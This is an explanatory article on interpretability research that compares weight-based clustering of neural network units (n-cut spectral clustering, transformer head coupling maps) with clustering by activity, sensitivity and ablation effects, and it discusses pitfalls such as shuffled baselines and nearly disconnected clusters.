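# Divergence between weight-based and function-based clusterings of neural network units

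## Three ways to group the units of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through many simple elements called units. Programmers choose the layout, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units (the weights) until the outputs are mostly right. Programmers do not decide what each unit does, so anyone who wants to know how the trained network works has to find out what its parts do. One way to start is to sort the units into groups.

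Weight-based clustering groups units that are strongly connected to each other. Function-based clustering groups units by what they do while the network runs, using either when they are active or how they affect the output. These three methods can give different groups for the same network, and few studies have compared weight-based and function-based groups directly.

### A small network to picture

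In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to sort images of handwritten digits into ten classes, 0 to 9. The network has 784 input units, one for each pixel in an image, followed by a layer of 20 units, a layer of 10, and an output layer of 10, one for each digit. A layer here is a set of units that don't connect to one another, and every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The two middle layers are called hidden because they are neither input nor output.

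Each connection has a weight, which can be positive or negative. To compute a hidden unit's value, called its activation, the network multiplies each number from the previous layer by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The output unit with the highest value gives the answer. After training, the network's 15,980 weights stay fixed, while the activations change from image to image. After training on 60,000 images, this network got 94.64% of 10,000 new ones right.

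Ablation means removing a part to see what breaks. Neuroscientists have long done this with brain tissue. In the digit network, Meyes and colleagues set all the incoming weights of one unit to zero. Their network has no biases (constants that many networks add to a unit's total), so the unit then gives zero on every image, as if it were not there. They did this to one unit at a time and tested the network again. Some results from the first hidden layer:

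| Unit removed | Fall in overall accuracy (percentage points) | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fell by more than 80 points, 6 and 8 by around 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | accuracy on 5 rose by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | damage mainly to some of the 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 | damage mostly to 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | little damage |

A list of losses like this, one per digit, is the unit's ablation profile. A profile with losses near zero can mislead. Four of the 20 units in the layer barely mattered when removed alone, which could mean that they do nothing or that other units can compensate for them. Such compensation does occur in this network, since Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together hurt performance more than the combined effect of removing each one separately.

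The same thing happens in much bigger networks. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six units in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that push it to follow the article "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing any one of the six does almost nothing. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word, which had averaged 0.57, by 0.42 on average. After "Diagnostic services play an", for instance, the preferred word switched from "essential" to "crucial".

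### From units to groups

The definition of a unit depends on the network. In an image network, a unit may be a channel, a small filter applied across the picture. In a language model, it may be a single neuron, an attention head (a component that carries information from one position in the text to another), or one coordinate of the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its result. A partition assigns every unit to exactly one group, or cluster. The 20 units in the first hidden layer of the digit network allow about 52 trillion different partitions, so a researcher needs a rule for picking one.

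A rule based on weights starts by drawing the network as a graph, with a point for each unit, a line for each connection, and heavier lines for larger weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) then uses spectral clustering, an algorithm that cuts a graph where its links are weak, to look for groups with heavy lines inside and light lines between them. This method doesn't run any images through the network. In the digit classifier, a group might contain a patch of pixels, a few hidden units and one or two outputs. It would normally span several layers, because two units in the same layer have no line between them and can only be grouped together through units they both connect to.

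To group units by activity, the researcher runs the network on a set of images, records every activation, and clusters units whose activations rise and fall together. Units in the same cluster are similar in how they respond to inputs.

Grouping by effect compares units by what happens to the output when their activations change or are removed. Ablation profiles are one way to do this, but the table shows that comparing them requires some decisions. Units 12 and 20 both matter for 1 and 9, but removing unit 12 lowers overall accuracy three times as much and also severely reduces accuracy on 4 and 7. Whether the two belong together depends on whether the measure of similarity counts the size of the damage or only its pattern. The four units that can each be removed with almost no harm would also form a neat cluster, although that may be all they have in common.

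Putting each unit in exactly one group is a strong assumption. Shilov and colleagues partitioned their neurons six times, from coarse to fine, and pooled the results, so one neuron can belong to several groups. They also set aside 17 neurons that ranked among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. Even tasks that share the same units can be separable, which is a harder problem for grouping units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks (which feed their own activations back in at each time step) trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, removing particular combinations of activations, spread over many units, could cleanly disable one of two unrelated tasks and spare the other, but removing whole units could not. For such a network, any partition of units may be a poor guide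 to the tasks, however the units are grouped.

### Do the same units fall together?

Computing all three partitions for the same trained network shows whether two units grouped together by their weights are also grouped together by their activity or by their effect.

Researchers have more often asked related questions. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped the units of the same image classifiers once by weights and once by correlated activity, but they compared each grouping with random sets of units and did not check whether the two groupings had the same members. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, did compare members, but only between groupings by activity and groupings by effect, not by weights. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization*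 (2025) gives two scores for the same recurrent network, one for how sharply its weights divide into groups and one for how sharply its activity does. These scores can be equal even when the two groupings have different members.

There is good reason to expect the groupings to match, because after training, the weights and the image together determine every activation in the digit network. Two units in the first hidden layer with nearly the same incoming weights will be active for nearly the same images. If their outgoing weights are also similar, removing either unit should do similar damage. They will also share their strongest partners in the weight graph, so clustering by weights should tend to keep them together.

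Some evidence suggests that weights carry this sort of information. Meyes and colleagues found that a unit's importance correlated with how far training had moved its incoming weights from their random starting distribution. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that the total size of a unit's weights helped predict the damage from removing it, both overall and on the class it mattered to most. These results are encouraging but limited, because they concern only how much a unit matters, and two units can matter equally while doing quite different things.

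The case against expecting a match starts with the data. Filan and colleagues trained some networks on images that show two digits side by side, where the right answer is the last digit of their sum. They reasoned that such a network could profitably give some units to the left digit and others to the right. Suppose one did this perfectly. Its weights would divide into a left group and a right group. Now run it only on images in which the two digits happen to be the same. A left-hand unit that responds to 7s and a right-hand unit that responds to 7s will be active on the same images every time, and clustering by activity will tend to pair them, cutting across the wiring. Go back to unrelated digits and the pairing disappears, though not one weight has changed. (This is a thought experiment. Filan and colleagues measured the weights of these networks, not their activity.)

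A unit's effect depends on everything between it and the output, so two units can be active on exactly the same images while one raises the score for 3 and the other raises the score for 8. Units with similar effects can also be active on different images. For example, some people write a 7 with a bar through it and some without. If a network had one unit for each style, the two would rarely be active together, so grouping by activity would separate them, but removing either would make the network misclassify some 7s.

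How well a unit's activity predicts the effect of removing it depends a good deal on which effect one measures. Zhou and colleagues studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and contains a unit that responds to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Across units, they found that class selectivity (how strongly a unit's activity favours one class) was a poor predictor of the overall drop in accuracy but a useful predictor of the drop on the worst-hit class. Even the second relationship may be weak. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between selectivity and the drop on the worst-hit class, and notes that many highly selective units were unimportant.

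### Two meanings of "module"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "module". In graph theory, a module is a set of points with dense or strong links among themselves and sparse or weak links to everything else. In engineering, a module is a part that does a separable job, like a car's windscreen wipers, which a mechanic can test on their own and which can fail without stopping the car. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, liken modularity to artistic beauty, which people agree is important but cannot define.

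Hod and colleagues describe how a network would work if it were modular in the engineering sense. Its task would divide into necessary sub-tasks, each carried out by only one group of units, and no group would carry out more than one. Removing a group should then hurt performance, and its units should respond to related features of the input. Neither condition is about how the units connect.

Dense wiring within a group of units does not guarantee that the group does a separable job. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), Béna and Goodman built networks out of two densely wired halves, gave each half its own digit to recognise, and varied the number of connections between the halves. Networks that were clearly modular by their wiring still showed only weak specialisation. Lange and colleagues think that wiring modules and functional modules should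 be related, but describe the actual relationship as unclear.

The graph-theory sense is also not tied to weights. A researcher can draw a graph whose lines represent correlated activity, or similar effects on the output, and look for dense groups in it, as Lange and colleagues do. So when a study reports that a network is modular, readers need to know what the lines in the graph represent and, separately, whether anyone tested if the groups perform a function.

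### Why the match matters

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe explaining a trained network as a cycle of splitting it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Single units often make bad parts, because many of them respond to several unrelated things and a large network has far too many to explain one at a time. Groups of units are the obvious alternative, provided they correspond to jobs. If a group contains half the units for one job and a third of those for another, no short description of it will be true, and a researcher who removes it to get rid of one behaviour will damage others. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the best way to divide a network depends on what the researcher wants to predict or change, so there may be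 no single correct set of groups. But a weight-based partition that did match jobs would have a large practical advantage. Groupings by activity or effect can only reflect what the network does on the inputs researchers try, whereas all the weights are available from the start, including those behind jobs that the test images never trigger.

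## Grouping units by their weights

In 2021, Filan and colleagues turned trained image classifiers into graphs and divided each graph into 12 clusters. Their procedure is simple, and newer methods have most of the same difficulties.

### Drawing the graph

In the graph of a network like the digit classifier, the weight of a line is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so connections of −0.8 and 0.8 give the same line. Biases are not used. Filan and colleagues pruned many of their networks, deleting small weights during a last phase of training until 90% of the weights were gone. They left out any unit that had lost all its connections.

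In a convolutional network, the units are channels, and a small grid of weights connects a channel in one layer to a channel in the next. The weight of the line between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in that grid (its L1 norm). Using the square root of the sum of squares instead gave similar results. The graph includes only the hidden convolutional channels, not the input or the fully connected layers at the end.

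Many of these networks also use batch normalisation, which divides each channel's output by its typical spread and multiplies it by a learned factor, γ. The stored weights are then an inaccurate measure of how strongly one channel affects the next. To correct for this, Filan and colleagues divide the weights by the same spread and multiply them by γ before drawing the lines between channels.

### Cutting it

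The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how well a partition keeps heavy lines inside clusters. Call the total weight of a unit's lines its degree, and the sum of the degrees in a cluster $X$ its volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X)$. If $W(X, \bar{X})$ is the total weight of the lines leaving $X$, then for $k$ clusters

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Suppose lines with a total weight of 5 join two clusters, and the lines inside the clusters total 10 and 5. A line inside a cluster counts twice towards the cluster's volume, once for each end, so the volumes are 25 and 15. The n-cut is 5/25 + 5/15, or 0.53. Dividing it by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's volume that comes from lines crossing its border, here 27%. With 12 clusters, the n-cut can range from 0 to 12, and sorting units at random into 12 equal clusters would give an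 n-cut of about 11.

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is intractable for large graphs (the problem is NP-hard). Spectral clustering solves an easier version, in which each unit gets a number instead of a cluster, and strongly connected units should get similar numbers. Let $A$ be the table of line weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of degrees. The algorithm computes eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D - A)$. Each eigenvector $u$ gives a number $u_i$ to every unit $i$, and its eigenvalue is

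$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(u_i - u_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i u_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the degree of unit $i$. A small eigenvalue means that heavy lines rarely join units with very different numbers. If the graph consisted of 12 separate pieces, 12 eigenvalues would be exactly zero, and their eigenvectors would be constant within each piece. In a real network the pieces are joined and the numbers are only roughly constant.

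The algorithm takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which gives each unit $k$ coordinates. It then groups the units with k-means, which places $k$ centres, assigns each unit to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its units, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Filan and colleagues used $k = 12$ for their main results.

### Comparing with shuffled weights

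A low n-cut doesn't necessarily mean that training organised the network. Pruning lowers the n-cut even in a network that has learned nothing, because a graph with fewer lines is easier to cut. Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 shuffled copies of each network, randomly redistributing each layer's weights among its pairs of units, and clustered each copy. They call a network absolutely clusterable to the extent that its n-cut is low, and relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with those of its shuffled copies.

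The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, and five were trained for each setting. Some had dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, and some had an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. Before training, such networks score between 10.2 and 10.4. The last two rows of the table are for the images of two digits side by side. In one set the digits are unrelated and the network has to add them, and in the other both digits are the same and the answer is that digit.

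| Task and training | N-cut (average) | N-cut of shuffles (average) | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Single digits, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Single digits, pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Single digits, pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Single digits, pruning and L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Two identical digits, pruning | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
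| Two unrelated digits, pruning | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |

Pruning lowers the n-cut a lot, and dropout widens the gap between a network and its shuffled versions. The effect of dropout is odd because dropout should encourage units to rely on many partners instead of a few, and so weaken clusters, as *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the first version of this work, points out.

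The gaps are reliable but small. Even with both pruning and dropout, about 70% of an average cluster's line weight leaves the cluster, compared with 77% in the shuffles. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes its trained networks as still "rather monolithic". It also found less clustering on harder images. Ten pruned networks were trained without dropout on small grey photographs and divided into four clusters. Only one was more strongly clustered than all 320 of its shuffles, and five were less clustered than every shuffle.

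Learning seems to be responsible for the structure. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks could not learn the labels and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When they cut the set to 3,000 images and trained for longer, all ten networks without dropout memorised the labels, and each was more clusterable than every one of its shuffles. Clusterability also depends on the sizes of the weights, not just on which ones survive pruning. In the pruned networks they examined, shuffling only the surviving weights raised the n-cut, even though the same pairs of units stayed connected.

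It is less clear how the clusters relate to the task. A network trained on pairs of unrelated digits should benefit from handling each side separately, and the gap between these networks and their shuffles is 0.72, against 0.11 for identical digits. With pictures of clothing, however, the gaps are 0.41 for unrelated pictures and 0.35 for identical ones, and the networks for unrelated pictures have the higher n-cut. Another test went against the idea that different regions of a network handle different kinds of input. A network trained on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines (to be counted) had an n-cut between those of networks trained on either alone, when it should have been lower than both if the idea were right.

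Convolutional networks also gave mixed results. Small ones, with three convolutional layers of 64 channels, never had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles after pruning. Filan and colleagues also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, though some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125 and its shuffles averaged 4.185, a difference of only 1.4% but about 60 times the spread among the shuffles. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94, so nearly all of its clusterability comes from the layout its designers chose.

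These results are from 2021 and concern only image classifiers. Filan's later dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, reports that some, but not all, of the clusters matter to performance and respond to consistent features of the input. Other researchers have since changed the criterion for grouping units or studied networks whose graph is harder to construct.

### Dense connections and similar connections

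Units in the same layer are not connected to each other, which is awkward for a method that looks for densely connected groups. In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) argue that the usual assumption of such methods, that there are more connections within groups than between them, suits friendship networks but not layered neural networks. They group two units of a layer together if both connect to the same units in the previous layer and the same units in the next.

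Watanabe and colleagues first treat each connection as present if its absolute weight reaches a threshold and absent otherwise. They then assume that each group of units has its own probability of connecting to each unit in the neighbouring layers. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which group each unit probably belongs to and re-estimating the connection probabilities. They run it on one layer at a time, from ten random starting points, and keep the result that fits best.

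To test the method, they generated data from three independent small networks and trained a single network with 45 units per layer on the merged data. The method recovered the three parts. It still mostly worked with as many as seven bundles of connections added between the source networks, but failed with eight or more. A follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), repeated this result in a network with two hidden layers.

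The two criteria can disagree. The method of Filan and colleagues may well put a hidden unit in the same cluster as its strongest partner in the next layer, but the method of Watanabe and colleagues never can, because it only groups units within a layer. The criteria can also disagree about units in the same layer. Suppose hidden unit A connects to pixels 1 and 2, B to pixels 2 and 3, and C to pixels 3 and 4. Spectral clustering may put all of them in one cluster because a chain of connections joins them, even though A and C have no partner in common.

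However, it will not separate two units in a layer that have the same connections. The eigenvector equation makes each unit's coordinate proportional to the weighted average of the coordinates of the units it connects to, so units with matching absolute weights get identical coordinates. Units with similar connections therefore end up in the same dense cluster, though that cluster may also contain units whose connections differ.

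Spectral clustering can also group units by similarity directly. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) scales each unit's incoming weights to the same overall length, then uses spectral clustering to group units within a single layer that draw on similar inputs.

Under any grouping criterion, clear groups do not reliably indicate a better network. Watanabe and colleagues scored how well their groups separated and compared this with the network's error on new data. Clearer groups usually went with lower error when the inputs were independent (a correlation of −0.58 in one setting). The link disappeared with strongly dependent inputs, and the correlation was −0.03 in networks trained on statistics about Japanese municipalities.

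### Transformers

In transformers, the networks behind language models, no single weight or matrix of weights connects one attention head to another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that every head and every block of ordinary neurons reads from and adds to the residual stream, so any component can influence any later one. A graph of a transformer therefore needs lines between distant layers, and the researcher has to calculate each line's weight.

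Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, does this for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads. At each position in the text, its residual stream is a list of 768 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a 768-dimensional space. A head writes along some directions in this space and reads along others. If the matrix $W$ describes what one head writes and $R$ what a later head reads, the strength of the link is the coupling coefficient

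$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert \, \lVert W \rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $C$ is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier one writes. It reaches 1 only if each head uses a single direction and the two directions coincide. If the directions had nothing to do with each other, $C^2$ would average 1/768.

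A head's input determines what it looks for, which positions match, and what it copies from them. Each pair of heads in different layers therefore has three possible links, for a total of 28,512. About 47% are significantly stronger than chance alignment would produce, which is far too many for a useful graph. Wang instead compares each link with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers, and keeps those far stronger than the median. The cutoff is meant to allow no more than 5% false links, and 1,051 links pass.

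This procedure uses no text. Layer normalisation complicates it by rescaling the stream before each component reads it, by an amount that depends on the text. Wang builds the fixed part of this step into the reading matrices and leaves out the part that varies. The map shows which heads can communicate, but not which ones do so on a given sentence.

To find groups, Wang joins two heads with a line if at least one of their three links passed, and weights the line by the number that passed. The main connected piece of this graph has 133 of the 144 heads and 717 lines. The Louvain algorithm, which looks for a partition with high modularity, divides it into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. Modularity, Q, is the share of line weight inside communities minus the share expected if the lines were placed at random while each head kept its total line weight. Here Q is 0.283.

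Every community spans at least eight of the 12 layers. One community contains all five of the model's induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Wang had identified these heads separately, by their behaviour. Ablating the whole community removes most of the model's ability to copy in this way.

Louvain makes some random choices, so Wang ran it with ten seeds. Nine runs gave five communities and one gave six, with Q between 0.264 and 0.285. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84 between the main partition and the other nine, with a minimum of 0.67. The partition is thus fairly stable for this one trained model, but these runs can't show whether GPT-2 would develop the same communities if it were retrained.

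The Q of 0.283 is less impressive than it looks. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, show that even random graphs have high modularity, because there are so many ways to divide a graph that some of them will look good by luck. For a random graph with $S$ points in which each pair is linked with probability $p$, they estimate the best possible score as

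$$Q \approx \left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{S}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{pS}\right)^{2/3}$$

For 133 points and 717 lines, this comes to about 0.27. The comparison is rough, since the formula ignores the lines' weights and the fact that heads in the same layer cannot be linked. Still, Q alone gives little reason to think that GPT-2's communities are real. The agreement between seeds is better evidence, because a random graph tends to have many quite different partitions with similar scores. All five induction heads also ended up together in every run, which is better evidence than Q as well.

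### Choices that can spoil the result

The number of clusters matters most when it is very small. Filan and colleagues repeated their test on 40 pruned networks with other values of $k$, using 320 shuffles each. No network beat every shuffle with two clusters, but 37 did with four, all 40 with seven, and 39 with ten.

A rough calculation suggests why. If all the connections had equal weight and the cut fell between the first and second hidden layers, the n-cut would be 0.34. Both the trained networks and their shuffles scored between 0.31 and 0.33, so the algorithm had probably just separated the front of each network from the back. Shuffling weights within a layer can't change the score of such a cut, because the total weight between the two layers stays the same. The trained networks therefore couldn't score differently from their shuffles. Clusters that consist of whole layers are a sign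 of this problem.

One common way to choose $k$ is to sort the eigenvalues and look for the largest jump between consecutive ones, as *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* does. Another is to pick the number of clusters with the highest modularity score, but this can fail. *Neural Sculpting* (2023), which prunes networks and then clusters their units, reports that the score for a densely connected network is zero for any number of clusters.

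Discarding the signs of weights hides differences in function that no clustering score can reveal. Flipping the signs of half the weights in a digit classifier would almost certainly stop it working, but would leave its graph, clusters and n-cut unchanged. A unit that raises the score for the digit 3 and one that lowers it can be in the same cluster if their connections are equally strong. To detect this, a researcher has to check the original weights to see whether units in the same cluster push the output in opposite directions.

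Bad normalisation produces clusters built around a few units with very large stored weights. If such a cluster breaks up once the researcher corrects for batch normalisation, it was an artefact, because the correction doesn't change what the network computes. Some other rescalings of the weights also change the graph without changing the outputs. The coupling coefficient avoids the problem by dividing out the overall size of both matrices, but this means a head that writes very little can have links as strong as those of a head that writes a lot.

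Nearly disconnected groups are the most misleading, because they make the n-cut look excellent. Some of the networks that Filan and colleagues trained with an L2 penalty, which shrinks large weights most, had n-cuts close to zero, apparently because small groups of units had almost no connection to the rest. The researchers retrained those networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, explain why spectral clustering picks out such groups. A cluster of $g$ points may form a branching chain that hangs from the rest of the graph by one line. If all lines have weight 1, the share of the cluster's line weight that leaves it is $1/(2g - 1)$, or 1/13 for seven points. In a graph made of two large, genuine groups, where points in the same group are ten times as likely to be linked as points in different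 groups, about 1/11 of each group's line weight leaves it. The seven-point chain has the smaller share, so the algorithm tends to cut it off instead of separating the two groups. Large sparse graphs contain many such chains by chance.

The symptom is a very low score combined with very unequal cluster sizes. Zhang and Rohe hid half the connections in 37 real networks, most far larger than the classifiers here, and clustered what was left. Ordinary spectral clustering tended to cut off at most a few hundred points, and some of these clusters had no hidden connections between their own points. Adding a very weak connection between every pair of points produced clusters of thousands of points that also fit the hidden connections.

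The same fault can affect the shuffles. In the table above, the networks with an L1 penalty score 10.06 and their shuffles 2.72. The shuffles probably score low because the penalty left a few large weights among many tiny ones, and shuffling scattered the large ones into small, nearly isolated groups. If so, their low scores are an artefact, and the comparison reveals little about how the trained networks are organised, even though it makes them look remarkably hard to divide. Anyone using this test should check the cluster sizes in the shuffled networks as well as in the trained one.

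## Grouping units by activity, influence and ablation

To group units by function, a researcher gives each unit a profile and puts units with similar profiles together. A profile is a list of numbers that describes what a unit does while the network runs. Upstream profiles describe how a unit responds to inputs, while downstream profiles describe how it affects the output or the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Two units can match on one kind of profile and differ on another.

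| Profile | What it records about a unit | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Its activation on each input | Upstream |
| Input sensitivity | How much a small change in each part of the input would change its activation | Upstream |
| Task variance | How much its activation varies within each task | Upstream |
| Output or loss sensitivity | How much a small change in its activation would change the output or the loss | Downstream |
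| Ablation | How much performance falls on each task without it | Downstream |

### Four measures of similarity

Lange and colleagues used two upstream and two downstream measures on small digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each measure uses test images to score the similarity of every pair of units in the same layer.

The activity measure is covariance without its sign. If $h_i(x_k)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on image $k$ of $K$, and $\bar{h}_i$ is its average over all the images, then

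$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar{h}_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar{h}_j\big)\right|$$

Because the score uses an absolute value, two units get a high score whether their activity rises and falls together or reliably moves in opposite directions.

Input sensitivity compares which pixels would move each unit. The gradient $\nabla_x h_i$ is a list of 784 numbers, one for how fast the unit's activation changes as each pixel gets brighter. The measure multiplies two units' gradients pixel by pixel, adds up the products, and averages over images:

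$$S^{\text{i-sens}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x h_i(x_k)\cdot\nabla_x h_j(x_k)\right|$$

In the first hidden layer, a unit's gradient equals its incoming weights when the unit is active and zero when it is not. The score is therefore the similarity between the two units' incoming weights multiplied by the share of images on which both are active. The measure is function-based, but its first factor comes directly from the weights.

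Output sensitivity does the same at the other end. If $y_c$ is the network's score for digit $c$, then

$$S^{\text{o-sens}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

In the last hidden layer, these derivatives are the outgoing weights and are the same for every image, so the measure needs no data. It still differs from a weight graph because it uses the signs of the weights. Suppose one unit raises the scores for 3 and 8 equally, and another raises 3 and lowers 8 by the same amount. The products of their derivatives cancel, so their similarity is zero. In a graph built from absolute weights, both units would have identical edges to the output.

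The last measure uses the loss, $L$:

$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

The table of these second derivatives is a Hessian, taken with respect to activations, although most work on neural networks takes it with respect to weights. Each entry measures how much the effect of nudging one unit changes when the other unit changes. Lange and colleagues take the idea from the roboticist Hod Lipson, who argued that a function is poorly localised in a part of a system if that part's effect depends heavily on things outside it. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the entries are close to zero on any image that the network classifies with near certainty, so the score comes mostly from images it is less certain about.

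Each measure also has a normalised version:

$$\hat{S}_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\max\left(\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}},\ \epsilon\right)}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Normalising puts scores between 0 and 1 and turns covariance into the absolute value of the correlation. It keeps a few units with large swings in activity from dominating the clustering, but it also makes a unit that barely varies count as much as one that varies a lot, which is a drawback if large variations matter more to the rest of the network. Lange and colleagues ran all eight versions and found that the choice between upstream and downstream affected the clusters far more than normalisation did.

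### From similarities to clusters

Lange and colleagues treat the similarities as the line weights of a graph and look for the partition with the highest modularity, Q. They set each unit's similarity to itself to zero and divide the whole table by its sum, which gives a table $\tilde{A}$ whose entries add up to 1. A second table, $P$, has a row for each unit and a column for each cluster, with a 1 where the unit belongs to the cluster and a 0 elsewhere. Then

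$$Q(\tilde{A},P) = \mathrm{Tr}\big(P^{\top}\tilde{A}P\big) - \mathrm{Tr}\big(P^{\top}\tilde{A}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde{A}P\big), \qquad Q^* = \max_P Q(\tilde{A},P)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a table. This is simpler than it looks. For each cluster, take the share of all similarity that lies between its own members, subtract the square of the share that involves its members at all, and add up the results.

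In an example with four units in two pairs, the similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between units of different pairs. The similarities sum to 2.2, of which 1.8, or 82%, lies within the pairs. Each pair accounts for half of the total similarity, so the expected share is 0.5² + 0.5², or 50%, and Q is the difference, 0.32. Putting all four units in one cluster gives a Q of 0, and giving each its own cluster gives −0.25.

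Finding the best partition is intractable for large layers, so an algorithm approximates it in two steps. It first splits the units in two according to the signs of an eigenvector, then keeps splitting the parts as long as Q rises. Next, it picks units at random and tries each one in every cluster. It usually moves the unit to the cluster that gives the highest Q, but sometimes accepts a slightly worse one so that the search doesn't get stuck. Both steps improved the result.

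Unlike the n-cut method, this method doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. The algorithm could have used up to 64 clusters for each layer, but rarely used more than six. Training had little effect on the number of clusters, so that number is not good evidence of what a network has learned.

The size of Q is also hard to interpret. The expected share comes from a null model of randomly placed connections, and Lange and colleagues doubt that this model suits similarities. Correlations constrain one another. If units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and so do units 2 and 3, then units 1 and 3 must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Some clumping is therefore unavoidable, and a better comparison would be with randomised activity, whose correlations obey the same constraint.

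### Task variance

When a network performs several tasks, a researcher can describe each unit by the tasks in which its activity varies. In 2019, neuroscientists trained a network with 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. Some tasks required the network to respond in the direction of a stimulus, some in the opposite direction, and others required it to choose the stronger of two stimuli. An extra input signalled which task to perform.

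To find a unit's task variance, they switched off the network's random noise and ran the task with many different stimuli. If $r_i(j,t)$ is the activity of unit $i$ at time $t$ with stimulus $j$, and $\bar{r}_i(t)$ is its average over stimuli at that time, the variance for task $A$ is

$$\mathrm{TV}_i(A) = \Big\langle \big(r_i(j,t)-\bar{r}_i(t)\big)^2 \Big\rangle_{j,t}$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over stimuli and times. They then divided each unit's 20 variances by the largest of them, so that every profile peaks at 1. A unit with variances of 0.2 and 0.1 on two tasks gets the same profile as one with 2 and 1. They left out units with almost no variance on any task.

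The researchers then grouped the profiles with k-means. They tried every number of clusters from 2 to 30 and chose the one with the best silhouette score, which is high when units are much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest. This gave about 15 clusters, many of which corresponded to components that several tasks share. One was active mainly in tasks that require a response away from the stimulus, and another in both immediate and delayed comparisons of two stimuli.

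The researchers then lesioned clusters by setting all their outgoing weights to zero. Some of the clearest results came from two tasks in which the network receives two kinds of signal and has to ignore one of them. They sorted units by fractional task variance,

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{TV}_i(A)-\mathrm{TV}_i(B)}{\mathrm{TV}_i(A)+\mathrm{TV}_i(B)}$$

which is 1 for a unit that varies only in task $A$ and −1 for one that varies only in task $B$. Lesioning the units specific to the first task stopped the network from doing that task but left the other decision tasks intact. Lesioning the units that varied equally in both tasks damaged all the decision tasks.

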